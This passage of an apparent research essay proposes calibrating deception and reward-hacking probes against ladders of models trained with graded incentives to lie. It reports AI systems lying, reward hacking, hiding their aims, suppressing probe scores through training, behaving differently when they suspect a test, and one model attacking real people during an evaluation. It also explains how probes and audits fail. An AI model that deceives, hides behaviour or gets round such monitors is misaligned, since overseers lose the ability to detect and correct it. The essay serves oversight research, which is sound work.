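*Telling FIBS* weakens the case against a universal detector. Even simple linear probes reached a median AUROC of 0.90 on its hidden-goal models after training on 28 families of data, so the narrow training data in the earlier study may have been the main problem. Generalization was weaker when Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models to report their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on others. Deliberate underperformance was hard to detect in all three studies.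 Until further work reconciles these results, a ladder built on one kind of lie should count as calibrating a probe only for that kind.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how the model came to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but barely distinguished lies that the model told without instructions. Cooney and colleagues found a similar drop for lies learned in training. Their best activation probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers) of 0.81 on prompted lies and 0.65 on their organisms. When they gave the original models the gender-hiding instructions as a prompt, the probe scored 0.85, so the fine-tuning probably caused much of the drop in that case. A ladder should therefore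 use lies that the models learned in training.

### No published ladder yet

No published study seems to have trained separate models with graded incentives to lie and then compared a deception probe's readings with how much each model lied. Bottman and Oblomkov come closest, but their probe detects whether a case is true or false, not whether the model is lying about it. Jayabahu's three runs have many checkpoints, but the reward was the same throughout.

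*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) varied the share of misaligned training examples and reported the effect on behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B needed about 30 per cent misaligned data before its deception rate clearly rose, from 25.7 to 30.6 per cent. For Qwen2.5 7B, 2 per cent was enough to raise the rate from 18.9 to 22.8 per cent. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used probes to compare an honest and a dishonest version of each of five models, with no intermediate versions.

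### A ladder for lying

One design that would fill the gap has a model inspect batches of machine parts. It sees a table of measurements, works out whether the batch meets a made-up standard, and reports to a client. Half the clients want a pass and half want a fail, so neither answer is always dishonest. The prompt leaves out the standard, which every model has learned beforehand from the same documents, so a probe can't succeed by reading a copy of the answer from the prompt.

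When the client's wish agrees with the truth, an honest report earns 1 point and a false one earns nothing. When they conflict, an honest report earns $h$ points, a fee stated in the prompt, while a false report earns 1 point if unchecked and nothing if checked. The dose $q$ is the share of conflict episodes that go unchecked, and the model can't tell which episodes those are. In conflict episodes, a false report earns more on average than an honest one when $q > h$.

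If the fees are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in equal numbers, then at doses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 lying earns more reward than honesty in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of conflict episodes. This should produce models with intermediate rates of lying if they learn to take the fee into account. The episodes without a conflict may push the models towards pleasing the client at first. Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar effect, with bluffing rising early in runs that ended honest, so training should continue until the rate of false reports settles.

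The pilot may well fail. In three attempts, Jayabahu failed to train a model by reinforcement learning to lie only to rivals when the model had to infer the truth. A larger model might learn the task. Alternatively, every model, including the blanks, could first be fine-tuned briefly on the same mixture of honest and false reports.

After training, all the models would inspect the same several hundred new batches. For each false report, the experimenter would run two checks of what the model believed. In a fresh conversation that mentions no client or fee, the experimenter would ask the model whether the batch meets the standard. In the original conversation, after the report, the experimenter would ask it to predict the result of a confidential laboratory test. The experimenter would sample each check eight times and count it as passed if at least seven answers are right. A model that guessed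 would pass a given check 3.5 per cent of the time. A false report is a lie if the model passes both checks and an honest error if it passes neither. The rest are unresolved, and the experimenter should calculate the rate of lying twice, once counting them all as lies and once counting none.

Seven blanks and five models at each dose would match the reward-hacking ladder. Three control groups of five models each would cover the main ways in which a probe could be misled:

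- *Honest errors*: the documents these models learn from give a wrong standard. They make about as many false reports as the top-dose models, but sincerely.
- *Role-play*: these models learn to give false reports only when the prompt asks for a scene about a corrupt inspector, where nobody is misled.
- *Random payment*: these models receive the same bonuses as the top-dose models, but for randomly chosen reports.

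The main candidate should be a general probe, such as one trained on the *Telling FIBS* data. It should be fitted once, on the model that all the runs start from, and then frozen. A second probe, fitted on labelled lies and honest reports from the pilot models, shows how much a probe could detect with access to such examples. Each model's reading is the share of its conflict-case reports that the probe flags, with the cutoff set to flag 2 per cent of the blanks' honest reports.

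| Hypothesis | Belief checks as the dose rises | General probe's reading | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models lie more and the probe detects it | Truth still known | Rises | All three control groups read like the blanks |
| Lying turns into belief and the probe detects lying | Truth lost at high doses | Rises, then falls | The second probe falls too |
| Lying continues but the probe loses track of it | Truth still known | Rises, then falls | The second probe keeps rising |
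| The probe detects false statements | Either | Rises with false reports | Honest errors read high |
| The probe detects pretence | Either | May rise | Role-play reads high |
| The probe detects the effects of reward | Either | Rises with the dose | Random payment reads high |

As in the reward-hacking ladder, Kendall's $\tau$ must be at least 0.6, the detection limit must be at most 20 per cent, and there must be at least eight intermediate models, but the rate of lying replaces the hacking rate. The general probe also fails if its reading for any control group is more than a quarter of the way from its reading for the blanks to its reading for the five models that lie most, or if its readings drop while the belief checks show that lying continues. A drop at high doses is not a failure if the rate of lying drops too.

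If more than a fifth of all false reports are unresolved, the reference value is too uncertain to judge the probe against, so there should be no verdict.

A few extra models could provide pairs with the same final dose and different rates of lying. Bottman and Oblomkov produced such pairs on one set of logic problems by training a model with a generous reward for honesty and then cutting the reward. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67 per cent honest at a payoff that left the same model at most 47 per cent honest when it was trained at that payoff from the start. A deception probe should give clearly lower readings for the models that started with the generous reward.

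## Using a calibrated tool on a model with nothing planted in it

Once a probe passes on its ladder, an auditor would like to use it on an ordinary model, one that nobody deliberately trained to misbehave, and report that the reading matches a model trained at dose $d$. The ordinary model has no dose, so this is a comparison with the ladder. Lamp makers similarly give an LED a colour temperature of 2,700 kelvin because its light looks like that of an ideal glowing body at that temperature, even though the LED itself isn't that hot.

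The comparison rests on four assumptions:

- The ordinary model and the ladder share a base model.
- Their activations have the same statistics, apart from differences due to the behaviour.
- If the ordinary model has the behaviour, it acquired it in much the same way as the ladder models did.
- Nobody has trained the ordinary model against the tool.

Even a small violation can matter. In the worked example with invented data, the probe's mean reading rose from 0.17 to 0.51 as mean reliance rose from 10 to 65 per cent, or about 0.006 per percentage point. If something unrelated to the behaviour added 0.10 to every reading from a new model, the auditor would overestimate its reliance by about 16 percentage points. A model without the behaviour would give an average reading of 0.20, above the limit of the blank (0.162), and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it had the behaviour.

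### The same base model and the same activations

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that detected the trigger worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model, but didn't carry over to other base models.

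To test how well probes work on other models in the same family, Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to each developer's chat model and to a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

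The probes' ranking of cases held up better than the level of their readings. With the same cutoff, their false alarm rate on benign requests that sound harmful was 29 to 42 per cent in the base models and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones. A calibration curve depends on the level of the readings, so it could fail on a model where the probe still ranks cases well.

Smaller changes to a model can harm a probe more than larger ones. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four properties and then updated the two models they came from. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of tests after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, but in only 2 per cent after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits.

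The two studies seem to disagree, but Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos trained on. That probe had a large drop in 8 per cent of all tests, compared with 57 per cent for a probe that detects personal information. How well a probe survives therefore seems to depend heavily on what it detects, and neither study included one for deception or reward hacking.

Duan repaired the damaged probes without labelled examples by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and a similar map restored it in all nine cases.

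This repair could hide the change the auditor is looking for. If the auditor fits the map by least squares with a constant term, the mapped activations have exactly the same average as the old ones on the fitting prompts. A linear probe's average score on those prompts then returns to its old value, whatever the new model has learned. The auditor should therefore fit the map on unrelated prompts and apply the same procedure to the ladder models to check that it preserves the curve.

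A better solution is to build the ladder from an earlier checkpoint of the audited model, saved before the training stage under suspicion. This settles the first assumption and makes the second much more plausible. It requires the developer's cooperation, since outsiders rarely have such checkpoints.

### How the model acquired the behaviour

An ordinary model may have learned a bad behaviour from many small incentives over a long training run, while most published model organisms learned theirs from a narrow dataset. When Szablewski and colleagues matched the behaviour across training recipes, the recipe closest to ordinary training gave some of the lowest readings. A calibration curve based on narrow fine-tuning would therefore probably underestimate the behaviour in an ordinary model.

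How well a detector works also depends on how the model came to lie. Two of the four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested fell to about chance on lies learned in training.

Even a careful check of what a model believes may not show that two models learned the same thing. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents to believe that reward hacking is compatible with aligned behaviour. The model expressed this belief when questioned directly and defended it in debate, but the belief didn't prevent the broader misalignment that came with learning to hack. Training prompts that presented hacking as acceptable largely prevented it.

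An auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour arose should use ladders built with at least two recipes and report the full range of reliance they imply. If a reading corresponds to 15 per cent reliance on one curve and 60 per cent on another, the auditor should report 15 to 60 per cent.

### Training against the tool

If developers use a probe's score as a training signal, the model may learn to lower the score while keeping the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this happening with a frozen probe. The probe's average score fell on both harmful and harmless answers until the probe no longer flagged the harmful ones. The two kinds of answer remained separable, so a newly fitted probe would have told them apart.

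Such a model would look like a blank on a ladder's scale. But its readings on harmless text would also be unusually low, so an auditor should check whether they fall below those of every blank. A model that had learned to lower only its readings on harmful text would pass this check.

Developers can also weaken a tool without training on it. Suppose they make ten versions of a model, all equally affected, and release the one with the lowest reading. With the noise of 0.03 per model from the worked example, its reading would be about 0.05 too low on average, which corresponds to seven or eight points of reliance. An auditor therefore needs to know whether anyone used the tool to choose between versions.

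### Evidence from audits of planted models

AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, shows that a tool can give useful readings and still fail to improve an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and allowed it ten guesses at the end of each run. The investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary chat. Three tools that automatically tried many different prompts raised the rate to between 52 and 58 per cent. A tool that steered the model's activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

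Tools that used the models' internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confessing. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with stronger training against confessing, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Each group had only 224 runs with chat alone, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the tools helped with these models.

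Some tools gave good evidence when tested alone but helped the investigator little. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- *The investigator didn't use the tool.* When it could ask the model to continue a piece of raw text, it never did so in two thirds of runs.
- *The output distracted it.* After reading summaries from another auditing program, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone.
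- *It couldn't form the right hypothesis.* One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool pointed to features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Calibration could help with distraction, because an investigator who knows the detection limit knows which readings to ignore. It would do little about the other two problems. An experimenter should therefore also test whether investigators reach better conclusions about the ladder models when they have the calibrated reading.

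In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, three of four teams of human investigators discovered a model's hidden objective. The model had been trained to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the models that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. One such flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic later drew on methods from the game in audits of its production models.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, then built a similar organism from Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents describing 52 reward-model flaws, but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. They also retested two techniques from the game, which have the model write the user's next message or continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. These had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples from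 the original model, respectively, but the rates were near zero for the new one.

The replication used 100 samples per technique. A technique with a true rate of 1.2 per cent would find nothing in 100 samples about 30 per cent of the time, so its failure is weak evidence of a difference between the organisms. At a rate of 11.4 per cent, the chance of finding nothing is below 1 in 100,000, so the second technique worked less well on the new organism. If a technique can fail on a deliberate copy of the model it worked on, an auditor can't assume it will work on an unrelated one.

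The new organism had learned to resist direct questioning, and that resistance carried over to both techniques, even though it had not been trained against either. The assumption that a model was not trained against the tool therefore has to cover similar tools too.

An internal tool, a sparse autoencoder built for the original Llama model, looked more promising because one of its features became active when the organism exploited the flaws. However, the researchers already knew what the organism did, and the feature also responds to chemistry terms. They are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

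### Worst-case and realistic model organisms

*Three types of model organism* explains that researchers hope a worst-case organism will be strictly harder to handle than the real model they worry about. If that were true, a ladder of worst-case organisms would support the one-sided claim that an ordinary model that gives the same reading as a blank probably has less of the behaviour than the ladder's detection limit.

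The AuditBench models, which the post counts among the worst-case organisms, may not be the worst case for a tool that reads a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may make these models easier to audit than ones whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. The models are hard to question because they have learned to deny their behaviour, but their internals may be unusually easy to read.

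Realistic organisms, which the post calls "natural", come from plausible changes to ordinary training. A ladder needs them for its curve, because converting a reading into an amount of behaviour only works if the side effects are similar too. The coding loophole that earns reward part of the time is more realistic than a mixture of cheating examples and general instructions, because developers can easily leave such a loophole in a training environment by accident.

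Worst-case organisms are still useful for checking the detection limit. An experimenter could copy the finished models at each dose, train the copies to hide the behaviour under questioning, and measure reliance again. If the tool's readings fall while reliance stays the same, an auditor who suspects concealment should use the higher detection limit from the copies.

### Models that suspect a test

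A ladder's reference values come from behavioural tests, and the strongest models often detect that they are in one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

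A model can consider this possibility without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure. In 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

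Suppose that a model holds back in a share $a$ of test cases and shows only a fraction $k$ of its usual behaviour in those cases. If its true reliance is $u$, the test measures

$$u_{\text{test}} = u\,(1 - a + ak).$$

If $a$ and $k$ are the same for every model on the ladder, the reference values are all too low but stay in the right order. If suspicion rises with the dose, the order can change too. With $k = 0.25$, a model with 40 per cent reliance that holds back in 20 per cent of cases scores 34 per cent, while one with 60 per cent reliance that holds back in 90 per cent of cases scores about 20 per cent. A perfectly accurate tool would rank the second model higher, and would seem to be wrong because the reference values rank it lower.

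Tools that read a model's internals are less affected by this problem. A model that avoids exploiting a loophole or telling a lie because it suspects a test may still represent the loophole or lie internally. A probe for that representation could then give the same reading whether or not the model acts on it.

A probe for the intention to cheat should give a low reading when the model has no such intention during the test, but that reading would be weak evidence about what the model does elsewhere. A model that is considering whether someone is testing its honesty may represent deception strongly while answering truthfully, which could cause a false positive on a deception probe. Errors in the behavioural reference also carry over, because the reference sets the internal tool's scale. If the behavioural test measured 20 per cent reliance when the true figure was 60, the auditor would repeat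 that error whenever a new model gave the same internal reading.

Removing the transcripts in which a model mentions a test won't solve this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being evaluated. A more useful control is to give every ladder model the same tasks in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one, then plot a curve for each version. If the curves differ, the auditor should use the one from the prompts that most resemble the audit's and report the difference between the two.

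Auditors shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned task during an AISI evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

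According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. Behavioural results alone can't easily settle this.

### Is calibration still worth doing?

If a tool can't correctly order models whose differences the experimenter created and measured, we have little reason to trust it on a model whose behaviour is unknown. Ladder models are also usually easier to audit, because narrow training leaves a strong trace.

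One important exception is that a tool might fail on a ladder of small models but work on a large model. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. If a tool fails on the small models, its developers should have to show that it works on a ladder of larger ones.

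The main argument against calibration is that passing the test may create false confidence in a tool. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They think several workarounds are valuable but probably not enough on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools on model organisms from a single training recipe can also create this false confidence.

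A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a pass on the ladder should raise confidence in a tool. Suppose a tool has a 30 per cent chance of working on ordinary models. If it does, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and if it doesn't, it has a 50 per cent chance, because it may detect the side effects of training. A pass then raises the probability that the tool works on ordinary models from 30 to 44 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 8 per cent. If good controls cut the 50 per cent chance to 20, a pass raises the probability to 66 per cent.

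Calibration is worth doing as long as auditors limit what they conclude from a pass. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", in which a lie detector is one of several auditing tools, from a "strong hope", in which it supports, with at least 95 per cent probability, claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". A calibrated reading can serve the weak hope by helping auditors choose which models to investigate, but it can't clear a model by itself.

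### What a calibration report should state

The people who use a tool may not be the ones who calibrated it, so the report has to give them enough detail to judge whether the scale applies to their model. This is what it could contain for the probe in the worked example:

| Item | What to state | Entry for the invented probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Base model, what varied, and the doses | Cue reliability of 0.25 (blank), 0.82, 0.87, 0.91 and 0.96, all from one named base model |
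| Recipes | Training method, data, and number of different recipes | One recipe, so the spread between recipes is unknown |
| Seeds | Number of separately trained models at each dose | Seven blanks and five models at each other dose |
| Curve | Readings against measured reliance, with the spread between models | Mean reading rises from 0.17 to 0.51 between 10 and 65% reliance, then levels off |
| Detection limit | The limit and its error rates | A reading of 0.256, or about 23% reliance, with 5% error rates |
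| Controls | Every control and its result, including any not run | Blanks with a shuffled cue; no sham ladder, so the effect of the training data alone is unknown |
| Range of validity | Models, behaviours and conditions that the calibration covers | This base model, recipe and cue, from 23 to 65% reliance; not tested on models that hide the behaviour or suspect a test |

The report should also include the exact tool and the code that turns its scores into readings. When Cooney and colleagues rechecked a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), they found a discrepancy in the code that set its cutoff. The probe had reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but after the correction it caught 73.2 per cent.

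For an ordinary model with a reading of 0.30, the auditor could then write: "Models on this ladder with this reading follow the cue in roughly 20 to 39 per cent of cases. We have not shown that the same scale applies to this model." An auditor who has tested any of the four assumptions should report the results beside that statement and name the exact version of the model tested, because Duan recommends checking probes again after any fine-tuning.
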